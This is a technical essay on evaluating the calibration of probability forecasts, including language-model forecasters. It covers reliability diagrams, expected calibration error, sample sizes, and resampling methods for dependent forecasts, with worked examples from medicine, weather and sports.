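Analysts use the word "intercept" for two different quantities. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) measures calibration-in-the-large by holding the slope at 1 and estimating only the intercept. A negative value means the forecasts are too high overall. If the slope is estimated too, the intercept is the log-odds of the event when the forecast is 0.5, and it can be zero even when the forecasts are too high on average.

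Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the stated risks were both too high and too extreme. With no overall bias, a slope of 0.63 would make a stated risk of 0.9 correspond to a true risk of about 0.80, and a stated risk of 0.1 to about 0.20.

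Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they cannot be included in the regression. Yeh and colleagues had a related problem with near-certain forecasts in their calibration plots, so they set aside forecasts below 0.005 or above 0.995 and checked them separately. The same treatment works here.

Van Calster and colleagues warn that the intercept can be close to 0 and the slope close to 1 while the forecasts are still miscalibrated for some ranges of predicted probability. A reliability diagram is needed to find those ranges.

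### Building a reliability diagram

Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal of a reliability diagram, where observed frequency equals stated probability. Points below the diagonal mean the forecaster overpredicted.

The analyst first sorts the forecasts into bins. Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, are easy to read, but some may hold hundreds of forecasts and others only two or three. To avoid this, the analyst can use equal-count bins, ranking the forecasts and dividing the list into groups of the same size. Yeh and colleagues chose equal-count bins because basketball forecasts cluster near 0 and 1 late in the game.

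Each bin then needs a position on the horizontal axis. Yeh and colleagues use the median forecast, and other analysts use the mean or the midpoint of the bin. The mean is safest, because it equals the frequency that calibrated forecasts should produce. Suppose a bin from 0 to 0.1 holds eight forecasts of 0.01 for every two of 0.09. If they are calibrated, 2.6 per cent of the events will happen, which matches the mean of 0.026. Using the median of 0.01 would make these forecasts look too low, and using the midpoint of 0.05 would make them look too high.

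The vertical position is the fraction f of the bin's events that happened, and it needs an interval to show its uncertainty. The textbook interval, f ± 1.96√(f(1 − f)/n), breaks down near 0 and 1. If 20 events out of 20 happen, its width is zero, and it would reject a forecast of 0.99. The Wilson interval, which Yeh and colleagues use instead, runs from 0.84 to 1 in this case. Its formula, for a bin of n forecasts, is

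[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

In the bin with 200 forecasts near 0.70, 126 came true, and the interval is 0.561 to 0.694. It excludes 0.70, so the forecaster appears to have overpredicted.

But a diagram usually has several bins, each of which can give a false alarm. With ten bins and separate 95 per cent intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 40 per cent chance of falling outside at least one of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of bins. For ten bins, it raises z from 1.96 to 2.81 and widens the interval for our bin, which now runs from 0.531 to 0.719 and includes 0.70.

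The right interval depends on why the analyst looked at this bin. The narrower one applies if the analyst planned from the start to check forecasts near 0.70, perhaps because someone acts at that threshold. The wider one applies if the analyst chose the bin after drawing the diagram because it stood out from ten others.

### How the choice of bins changes the verdict

Suppose the same forecaster also said 0.78 on another 200 questions, and 170 of those events happened. The forecasts of 0.70 were too high by 0.07, and those of 0.78 were too low by 0.07. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 these errors cancel, because the mean forecast and the observed frequency (296/400) are both 0.74. Bins half as wide would show both errors.

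In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. When they tested a model that classified photographs, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

With little data, narrow bins give noisy frequencies, because each frequency is based on only a few outcomes. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked very different. Equal-count bins can also be unstable, because many forecasts may share the value at the boundary between two bins.

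Language models are especially prone to this because they favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and the model usually stated 90, 95 or 100 per cent. Changing from 10 bins to 20 shifted the measured calibration error by up to about 13 per cent of its value. For such a model, plotting one point for each frequently stated probability is often better than binning.

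### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the choice with a method they call CORP. It assumes that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. *Isotonic regression* then finds the curve that never falls and has the smallest squared distance from the outcomes. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve and is simple enough to do by hand.

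Suppose a forecaster used five probabilities, ten times each. An analyst first lists the observed frequency for each probability, from the lowest forecast to the highest. Wherever a frequency is higher than the next one, the analyst merges the two groups and assigns their combined frequency to both. The analyst repeats this until no frequency is higher than the next.

| Stated probability | Events out of 10 | Frequency | After one merge | Final curve |
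|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first merge joins the groups with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5. Their combined frequency of 0.45 is still above the third group's frequency of 0.3, so that group joins them too. Of the 30 events in the merged group, 12 occurred, a frequency of 0.4. Each flat stretch of the final curve is a bin whose edges are set by the outcomes. In this example, the flat stretch also means that the data give no sign that events forecast at 0.7 are more likely than events forecast at 0.3.

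The method produced two long flat stretches for the European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey. Rain fell on 12.5 per cent of the days with forecasts between 17 and 38 per cent, and on 48.1 per cent of those with forecasts between 40 and 81 per cent.

The final curve also gives a measure of miscalibration, which is how much the Brier score would improve if each forecast were replaced by its value on the curve. In the example, the score falls from 0.234 to 0.194, so the miscalibration is 0.040. The measure is never negative, because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore usually get a value above zero.

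Dimitriadis and colleagues draw *consistency bands* to judge whether the curve is further from the diagonal than chance would explain. They treat the stated probabilities as correct, simulate an outcome for every question, and run the algorithm on the results. After many repetitions, the band at each forecast value covers the middle 90 per cent of the simulated curves. They also offer confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true curve may lie.

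*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that these bands hold at each point separately, so a calibrated forecaster's curve can leave the band somewhere more than 10 per cent of the time. The bands also assume that the questions are independent, or at least interchangeable.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often reduce a reliability diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). For each bin k, one takes the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, then averages over the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each:

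ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |p̄ₖ − fₖ|.

In the five-value example, the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, so the ECE is 0.16. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used the same values on 50 questions would still have an average ECE of about 0.10, because chance moves some frequencies up and others down, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. With 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, a calibrated forecaster would average about 0.07, and with 2,000 questions about 0.02. An ECE therefore means little without the sample size, and it can't be used to compare two forecasters tested on different numbers of questions.

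Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the bias by simulating forecasters with known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated forecasters, and equal-count bins reduced it. They recommend two corrected measures. The first estimates the contribution of chance in each bin and subtracts it, and works better for forecasters who are close to calibrated. The second adds equal-count bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next, and works better for miscalibrated forecasters.

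The subtraction is easiest with squared gaps. In a bin with n forecasts and frequency f, chance adds about f(1 − f)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. For the bin with 126 events out of 200, the squared gap is 0.0049 and the correction is 0.0012, so the corrected gap is √0.0037, or about 0.061 instead of 0.07. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected total can fall slightly below zero. Such a value indicates no detectable error.

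To test only whether the forecasts are calibrated, one can compare the ordinary ECE with its value on outcomes simulated from the forecasts, as for the consistency bands. Van Calster and colleagues advise against an older alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Like the ECE, it depends on arbitrary groups. It also has little power, and its p-value doesn't indicate the kind or size of the error.

### How many questions a test needs

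Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions, because the standard error of the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The table below gives the approximate number of forecasts needed at a single stated probability for an 80 per cent chance of detecting overprediction, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent error rate. The last two columns apply the correction for ten bins.

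| Stated probability | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.05, ten bins | Gap of 0.10, ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 780 | 190 | 1,330 | 330 |
| 0.7 | 680 | 170 | 1,140 | 290 |
| 0.9 | 320 | 90 | 520 | 140 |

The first row is a cautious guide for the signed gap over a whole set of questions. Finding a gap of 0.10 takes about 200 questions, and finding a gap of 0.05 takes about 800. A diagram needs such numbers in every bin. Finding a gap of 0.05 anywhere in ten bins can take 10,000 questions, and few tests of forecasters have that many. For risk models in medicine, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise calibration curve. They consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope in smaller samples.

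The number of cases needed to estimate the calibration slope depends on how well the forecasts separate events from non-events. Pavlou and colleagues calculate the sample size needed for a standard error of 0.15, at which a slope of 0.7 would lie two standard errors below 1. When the event happens in 10 per cent of cases, this takes 510 cases if a randomly chosen event has an 80 per cent chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. If that chance is 64 per cent, it takes 2,020. Weak forecasters tend to give similar probabilities to everything, and a slope is hard to estimate from points that lie close together.

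### What language models have shown so far

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved before 11 October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 and GPT-5 had 0.042, while the market's prices had 0.069. Weaker models ranged from 0.06 to 0.2. The best and worst models differed most in their forecasts below 0.1 and above 0.9, where the best model was almost always right.

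These are good results, but 0.041 and 0.042 are too close to rank. The events comprised 72,136 yes-or-no markets, and the outcomes of markets on the same event are partly linked. If each event counted as one question, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten evenly filled bins would have an ECE of about 0.027 by chance. The models also saw the current market prices and could have copied them. Sports made up 76 per cent of the events, and sports have plenty of past results for learning base rates.

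*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports a similar result for football forecasts. It collected probabilities of a home win, draw or away win 24 hours before each match. The calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal, with no consistent bias. However, each curve shows the average forecast of seven model versions, and an average can be well calibrated even when the individual versions' forecasts are not.

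Other tests have found overconfidence. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than the base rate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 answers from EF-8B, a forecasting model that states a probability that its answer is correct. The model's ECE was 0.093. Its probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but answers it gave 0.93 were correct only 70 per cent of the time, and answers it gave 0.75 only 44 per cent. A recalibration line through those two points would put the true chance at a stated 0.5 at about 26 per cent, far below what the answers just under 0.5 suggest. A slope and intercept would therefore have described this model badly, and the diagram was needed to show where it was overconfident.

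The paper also reports results for a probe, a simple statistical readout trained to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated probabilities did, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.044.

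## Why many revisions of one forecast do not count as many observations

Suppose a forecaster revises 200 probabilities every day for 50 days. The file then holds 10,000 forecasts but only 200 outcomes. Real files often have a similar imbalance. Hoga and Lehmann, for example, had 94,707 forecasts for only 775 events with a fixed date. An analyst who enters every forecast as a separate observation in the tests of the previous section will find miscalibration in forecasters who are well calibrated.

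### Pooling leaves the average alone

Call Y − pₜ, the outcome minus the forecast, the residual at checkpoint t. If the forecasts are sequentially calibrated, every residual has an expected value of zero given what the forecaster knew at t. An analyst can give it any weight wₜ that was also known at t, and the expected value is still zero:

E[wₜ(Y − pₜ)] = E[wₜ · E[Y − pₜ | Iₜ]] = 0.

A forecast's weight may depend on the date, the topic, the forecast itself or the earlier revisions, but it must not depend on how long the question eventually lasted. Dividing each question's weight equally among its forecasts, to stop long questions from dominating, breaks this condition. In the two-day example, half of the questions resolve on Monday with a single forecast of 0.75, and all of those resolve yes. The other half have two forecasts, each with half the weight. A perfect forecaster then has a signed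 gap of −0.0625, as if the forecasts were too low by about six percentage points. With equal weight for each of the 1,500 forecasts, the gap is zero.

Reading the forecasts at fixed times and weighting the readings equally avoids this bias, but the variance of the pooled gap still needs attention.

### The covariance of two residuals

Take two checkpoints, s and a later one t. Both residuals have mean zero, so their covariance is the expected value of their product. Splitting the earlier residual into two parts, Y − pₛ = (Y − pₜ) + (pₜ − pₛ), gives

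Cov(Y − pₛ, Y − pₜ) = E[(Y − pₜ)²] + E[(pₜ − pₛ)(Y − pₜ)].

The last term is zero, because the forecaster knows the revision pₜ − pₛ at time t, and the expected value of Y − pₜ given that knowledge is zero. The first term is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability pₜ, averaged over the values that pₜ can take. Therefore

Cov(Y − pₛ, Y − pₜ) = E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)].

The covariance equals the variance of the later residual. It is positive whenever the outcome is still uncertain at t, so when an outcome surprises the forecaster, all the residuals for that question tend to be in the same direction.

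Write vₜ for E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)] and number the checkpoints from 0. In the variance of the summed residuals, vₜ appears once as a variance and twice for each of the t earlier checkpoints, which makes 2t + 1 times in all. The coin question, with a forecast before each of its five tosses, gives these numbers:

| Tosses seen | Variance of the residual | Times counted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
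| 1 | 0.2148 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.1797 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1406 | 7 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.0938 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Total | 0.88 | | 3.62 |

If the residuals were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.88. The true variance is 3.62, about four times as large, so a standard error that assumes independence is about half what it should be. Over 100 runs of the question, an analyst would calculate a standard error of 0.019 for the pooled gap when the correct one is 0.038. A test that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would reject these exact forecasts about 33 per cent of the time.

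The error is largest when the forecasts don't change. Suppose a forecaster gives 200 questions a probability of 0.70 and repeats it for 50 steps. The other 49 copies of each forecast add no information, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.21/200) = 0.032, the same as for one forecast per question. Treating all 10,000 forecasts as independent gives 0.0046. If 134 of the events happen instead of the expected 140, the gap is 0.03 and the correct z value is 0.93, which is unremarkable, but the pooled calculation gives 6.5. A calibrated forecaster would fail the pooled test 78 per cent of the time.

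In a sequentially calibrated stream, later forecasts are on average closer to 0 or 1, so the average uncertainty vₜ never rises. With K equally weighted checkpoints, the pooled calculation therefore understates the standard error of the gap by a factor between 1 and √K. Mishra (2026), in *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models*, gives a factor of roughly √120, or about 11, for forecasts made before every ball of a run chase in Twenty20 cricket, where about 120 balls share one result. This is the upper limit for the signed gap. The factor would be about 9 if vₜ fell in a straight line from the first ball to the last. Mishra's test data contain 18,010 balls but only 164 matches, and Mishra resamples the matches.

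### Which tests go wrong

The Wilson interval for a bin uses the number of forecasts as its sample size. In the earlier bin with 126 events out of 200, the interval ran from 0.561 to 0.694. With 50 copies of each forecast, it would run from 0.620 to 0.639. In a reliability diagram, the forecasts for one question can also fall into several bins as they are revised. A few surprising outcomes can then pull several neighbouring points to the same side of the diagonal, which looks like a systematic error.

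Chi-squared tests, including the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, divide the squared gap between the forecast and observed frequencies in each bin by the variance expected if the observations were independent, then add up the results. For a calibrated forecaster with ten bins, the total should average about 10. If every forecast stands unchanged for 50 steps and each step is counted as a separate observation, the total averages about 500.

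Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, showed that a chi-squared test relies on independence both to justify treating the bin counts as normally distributed in large samples and to calculate their variances and covariances. The normal approximation can hold under some dependence, but the variances and covariances then have to be estimated from the data. Bröcker simulated 100 ensemble forecasts, each made ten steps ahead and reliable by construction. In an ensemble forecast, a weather centre runs its model several times, and the observed value should be equally likely to take any rank among the runs. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.0019 and would have wrongly rejected the forecasts as unreliable, while a corrected test gave 0.72. The forecasts were dependent even though each had its own outcome, because the periods they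 covered overlapped.

Switching to a bootstrap does not help if it resamples individual forecasts, because it treats them as independent. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, it then understates the variance in the same way. Consistency bands also fail in this way if they are computed by simulating a separate outcome for every forecast. Multiplying e-values, a measure of evidence used in sequential tests, has the same problem if the steps share an outcome.

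### Keeping one forecast, or resampling whole questions

The simplest remedy is to keep one forecast per question, as in the previous section, though the questions must still be unrelated. This loses less precision than one might expect from the number of forecasts dropped. For 100 runs of the coin question, the opening forecasts alone give a gap with a standard error of 0.050. Pooling all five forecasts from each run reduces it only to 0.038, while the last forecasts alone give 0.031 because the outcome is less uncertain by then. The opening and last forecasts test calibration at different moments, so an analyst should choose the moment that matters to the people using the forecasts.

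To use all the forecasts, one can run a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the file contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every forecast and the outcome of each question drawn.
3. Recompute the gap, the ECE or the whole diagram from this new file.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

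The method allows any dependence among forecasts within a question, but it assumes that the questions are independent and that there are enough of them. With a dozen questions, the intervals tend to be too narrow. If every question in a bin resolved yes, every resample will also contain only yes outcomes, and the interval will have zero width. A Wilson interval with the number of questions as its sample size is safer in such cases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does something similar with 670 answers to 52 prompts, for which only summary rates remained. It calculates the Wilson interval as if there were 52 observations, which makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as it would be with 670.

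Some evaluations of language models now use cluster resampling. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tests calibration on 2,000 decisions about 400 cases, and resamples whole cases, keeping the five decisions about each case together. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) measures how much the choice of resampling unit matters in a related setting, where a model answers survey questions as 500 imagined respondents. Many respondents had identical descriptions, so there were at most 120 distinct prompts, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the intervals 1.6 to 3.5 times as wide, though none of the paper's conclusions changed.

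The difference can also be small. Lin and colleagues computed a language model's calibration error over 300 attempts at answering questions, with about three checkpoints per attempt on average. Resampling whole attempts gave an interval of ±0.032, and resampling individual checkpoints gave ±0.027. They still recommend resampling whole attempts, because the dependence between checkpoints grows with the length of the task.

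The covariance formula provides a third option that needs no resampling. The sum of (2t + 1)pₜ(1 − pₜ) over every checkpoint of every question estimates the variance of the summed residuals. If the checkpoints have different weights, the factor 2t + 1 becomes wₜ(wₜ + 2Wₜ), where Wₜ is the sum of the weights at the question's earlier checkpoints. This method is quick and works with fewer questions than a bootstrap, but it requires sequential calibration, not only calibration at each moment.

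The forecaster who said 0.7 or 0.3 on the first day and 0.5 on the second met only the weaker condition. The summed residuals for a question have a true variance of 0.88, but the formula gives 0.96. With other kinds of predictable revision, the formula can give too small a variance and so produce false alarms about the gap. A cluster bootstrap would give the right variance in either case. If the two methods disagree by much more than chance would explain, that is a reason to test the revisions.

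### Methods that learn from the data

Forecasts are often corrected before they are tested, for example with a recalibration line fitted to earlier answers. A different set of questions would have given a different line, so the interval should include the line's uncertainty. Resampling the corrected forecasts leaves this uncertainty out, because every resample reuses the same line. To include it, the analyst has to refit the line in each resample.

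Lin and colleagues do this with a nested bootstrap. In each resample they split the attempts into two halves, fit the correction on each half and apply it to the other. A resample contains some attempts several times, so they assign all copies of an attempt to the same half to avoid testing the correction on outcomes it was fitted to. A resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct attempts, so each correction is fitted to less varied data than the original one was, and the intervals may be slightly too wide.

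How much repeated forecasts help in fitting a model is a separate question from how much they help in testing one. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, studied fitting with an invented version of American football whose true win probabilities they could calculate. The ball moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays, and reaching either end scores a point. They simulated 4,101 games, as many as in a real 16-year data set, and fitted a machine-learning model to predict the winner from the time, the score and the ball's position.

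They then estimated the *effective sample size*, the amount of independent data that would have produced an equally accurate model. It was 56 per cent of the plays, or about 128,000 plays each from a separate game, far more than the 4,101 games they had. The plays of one game share a winner, but they pass through many combinations of score and position, and each combination adds information for fitting a model.

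This 56 per cent does not apply to a calibration test. For the pooled gap in the coin example, five forecasts count as about 1.2 independent ones, or 24 per cent. In the example with 50 identical forecasts, the figure is 2 per cent. Even for fitting, the percentage changes with the amount of data. Brill and colleagues found 31 per cent with half as many games and 84 per cent with twice as many.

Brill and colleagues also found that cluster bootstrap intervals can contain the true value too rarely when the model is flexible. They built intervals for the model's win probabilities that should have contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. The intervals contained it 60 per cent of the time when they resampled plays, 71 per cent when they resampled games, and 76 per cent when they resampled games and then plays within each game. They attribute the shortfall to the bootstrap reusing old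 observations instead of drawing new ones. To reach 90 per cent, they had to draw only 35 per cent as many games in each resample, and they could find that number only because they knew the true probabilities. An interval for a fixed forecaster's average gap is easier to estimate because nothing has to be fitted, but narrow intervals around a flexible recalibration curve may overstate its precision.

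### When the questions are linked

Resampling questions accounts for dependence within each question but not for dependence between questions. Suppose the 200 questions at 0.70 form 20 groups of ten, and all ten questions in a group resolve the same way because they depend on a single event, such as an election. The file then contains only 20 independent outcomes.

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error of the gap |
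|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 10,000 | 0.0046 |
| Questions | 200 | 0.032 |
| Groups of questions | 20 | 0.10 |

A bootstrap over questions would give 0.032. It changes how often each question appears, but every copy keeps the actual election result. It also draws the ten linked questions as if each had been decided separately.

Weak correlations between questions also matter if they are widespread. If every pair of n residuals has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With 200 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.107, the same as for about 18 independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation could not bring it below about 0.10.

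When the groups are known and separate, the remedy is to resample whole groups. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) does this with clusters of related forecasting questions. In the household games that Lin and colleagues used, the natural group is the game, because the model attempted each one several times and some games are harder than others. The method assumes that the groups are independent and needs a reasonable number of them, so three topics are too few even with a thousand questions each.

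A question can also belong to two groups. Every basketball game involves two teams, and each of them plays many others, so the games cannot be divided into groups that share no teams. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner therefore use a *dyadic bootstrap*. Within each season, they draw teams with replacement and count how often each one is drawn. A game's weight is the product of its two teams' counts. If one team is drawn twice and its opponent three times, their game counts six times. If either team is not drawn, the game is left out. They then rescale the weights to keep the season's total number of games unchanged. The same weighting could be used for a forecasting platform, where each forecast belongs to both an event and a forecaster.

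The dyadic bootstrap assumes that games without a team in common are independent. Its theory also assumes that a season has many interchangeable teams, so Pipping-Gamón and Wyner checked the method on simulated data that followed the real schedules. The data had no miscalibration, and they varied how strongly a shared team linked the games. A test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate gave false alarms in 0 to 4.4 per cent of the simulations for basketball and 0 to 3.2 per cent for American football. The rate was zero when shared teams had no effect. The method is therefore cautious and can miss real miscalibration when the links are weak.

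News can link questions that have no team, topic or task in common. A sudden war, for example, affects questions about oil prices, elections and air travel in the same week. To allow for this, one can resample blocks of calendar time, keeping all the questions in a block together. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner added two-week blocks to their dyadic bootstrap by multiplying each game's weight by the number of times its block was drawn. In their main test, they still found too many extreme collapses in ESPN's basketball forecasts (p < 0.001) and no fault in its football forecasts.

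Each block must last longer than the effects of the news, and there must be many blocks. These requirements conflict in short evaluations. The 330 news questions that Goel and colleagues used all resolved within three months, which gives about six two-week blocks. Six blocks give little information about common shocks, whatever the resampling scheme. One can either report the interval with this caveat or repeat the evaluation in another period. Questions that stay open for months are also a problem because they span several blocks. Even if each question is assigned to a block by its resolution date, the blocks still share some news.

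### Rolling forecasts and Bröcker's tests

Links between questions matter less when the questions follow one another. If one question resolves before the forecaster gives a probability for the next, its outcome is part of the information behind the second forecast. Under sequential calibration, the two residuals are then uncorrelated, however closely related the events are, so only questions whose forecasting periods overlap can have correlated residuals.

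Bröcker (2021), in *Testing the reliability of forecasting systems*, builds tests for rolling forecasts on this fact. Consider a weather forecast issued every day for five days ahead. The forecasts for Monday and Tuesday have linked errors, because the forecaster issued both before seeing the weather in between. The forecast for Saturday goes out on Monday, once Monday's weather is known, so the errors for Monday and Saturday are uncorrelated. With a lead time of L steps, residuals are correlated only if they are fewer than L steps apart. Writing rₖ for the residual at time k, one can estimate the variance of the summed residuals as

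Σₖ rₖ² + 2 Σⱼ Σₖ rₖrₖ₊ⱼ, with j running from 1 to L − 1.

The test also requires that averages over time converge to their expected values. Bröcker concedes that one usually cannot establish this for real data. A changing climate or a change in the forecasting model could violate this requirement.

In simulations of monthly rainfall forecasts with a lead time of four months, the test rejected reliable forecasts at the intended rate, while a version without the correlation terms rejected them too often. Bröcker also applied the test to two years of daily temperature forecasts that the European weather centre issued five days ahead for a station near Bremen. The p-value was 0.171, which is no clear evidence of miscalibration.

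The test allows weights, as long as they depend only on information available at the time of the forecast. An analyst can therefore check cold and warm spells separately, or high and low forecasts. In one simulation the forecasts varied too little, but the unweighted test did not detect this because the errors cancelled in the overall average. Testing high and low forecasts separately did detect it.

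*Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) describes a test without bins for forecasts with a lead time of a single step. The test sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their residuals in that order. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of this running total, divided by √(Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)). For a calibrated forecaster with many forecasts, it exceeds 2.24 about 5 per cent of the time. The test has most power when neighbouring forecasts err in the same direction. In the earlier example, where forecasts of 0.70 were too high and those of 0.78 too low by the same amount, the statistic is only 1.60.

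These tests do not apply directly to pooled revisions of forecasts about fixed events, because each question's residuals stay correlated from its first forecast to its last. They can be used on one forecast per question, with the questions in order of resolution. For a language model, however, this order helps only if the model receives the earlier outcomes. A model that answers each question from a fresh prompt, with the same training cutoff, may repeat the same mistake on every related question, even when the first question resolved long before the model forecast the last.

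## Checking calibration across time and probability together

A reliability diagram for one checkpoint cannot show whether a forecaster's errors change as resolution approaches. Pooling the forecasts from every checkpoint in one diagram doesn't show this either, because errors in opposite directions at different checkpoints can cancel.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 questions a probability of 0.3 or 0.7 in the first week. In the second week, the forecaster raises 100 of the 0.3 forecasts to 0.7 and leaves the rest unchanged.

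| Week | Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 150 | 55 | 36.7% |
| First | 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Second | 0.3 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Second | 0.7 | 150 | 95 | 63.3% |
| Both | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 70% |

Both stated probabilities were too low in the first week and too high in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10 within each week but zero when the forecasts are pooled, because the errors cancel.

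The signed gap at each checkpoint shows the problem. The average forecast was 0.4 in the first week and 0.6 in the second, while half of the events happened, so the gap went from −0.10 to +0.10. Each gap has a standard error of 0.032, so both are about three standard errors from zero. The signed gap needs much less data than a diagram because it uses all the questions open at the checkpoint. Its sign also gives the direction of the error.

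When the same questions are open at both checkpoints, the change in the signed gap equals the average revision, because (p₂ − Y) − (p₁ − Y) = p₂ − p₁. The average revision, which can be calculated before any question resolves, is 0.2 here, whereas a sequentially calibrated forecaster's revisions should average about zero.

The signed gap still misses errors that cancel between high and low forecasts. To find these errors and see when they occur, one has to group the forecasts by time and stated probability at once.

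### Building a calibration surface

Yeh and colleagues check calibration across both time and probability using a calibration surface, which is a stack of reliability diagrams, one for each clock time.

1. Choose a clock time t and read one forecast per question.
2. Set aside the forecasts below 0.005 or above 0.995, to check separately.
3. Rank the others and divide them into M bins of equal size. Yeh and colleagues use ten.
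4. In each bin, find the median forecast and the Wilson interval for the frequency of the event, with the Bonferroni correction for M bins.
5. Repeat this at every clock time.
6. Join the upper ends of the intervals by straight lines, both from bin to bin and from one time to the next. This gives an upper surface, U(t, p). The lower ends give a lower surface, L(t, p).

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the observed frequency equals the stated probability at every time, so its graph is the plane f(t, p) = p. If this plane lies between the two surfaces everywhere, the check shows no miscalibration.

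A three-dimensional plot makes it hard to see whether a plane passes through a surface, so Yeh and colleagues reduce the surfaces to two curves over time. Write p̃ⱼ for the median forecast in bin j. At each time they plot the smallest upper margin and the largest lower margin:

Uₘᵢₙ(t) = minⱼ [U(t, p̃ⱼ) − p̃ⱼ] and Lₘₐₓ(t) = maxⱼ [L(t, p̃ⱼ) − p̃ⱼ].

The upper curve should stay above zero and the lower curve below it. If the upper curve falls below zero, the whole interval in at least one bin lies below the stated probability, so the forecaster overpredicted there. If the lower curve rises above zero, the forecaster underpredicted in at least one bin. Both can happen at once, for example when high forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low.

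Suppose a bin has a median forecast of 0.70 and 68 of its 121 events happen. The corrected interval runs from 0.435 to 0.681, so the upper margin is −0.019. If no other bin has a smaller margin, the upper curve is at −0.019 at that time. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequency of 0.56 is much larger, at 0.14. The curves also don't show which bin caused a breach, so one has to return to the reliability diagram for that time to find it.

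### ESPN's basketball forecasts

Yeh and colleagues tested the win probabilities that ESPN published for 1,213 basketball games in the 2018–19 season. They averaged entries logged at the same moment of a game, which left 396,991 updates. With this many updates, calibration can be checked at almost any point in the game, but each clock time has at most 1,213 results, or an average of about 121 in each of ten bins.

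They found ESPN's forecasts generally well calibrated throughout the game. The forecasts they had set aside were also consistent with the results. In 555 games ESPN's probability of a home win exceeded 0.995 at some point, and the home team won 553 of them. In 343 games it fell below 0.005 at some point, and the home team won one of them.

To test whether the curves could detect a fault, Yeh and colleagues built a deliberately flawed logistic regression that predicted the winner from the score difference alone. They left out the intercept, so the model could not allow for home advantage. At the start of a game, when the score is level, it gave every home team a 0.5 probability of winning, although home teams had won 59.3 per cent of games from 2008 to 2017. The curves showed poor calibration early in the game and better calibration towards the end, when the score matters more than the venue.

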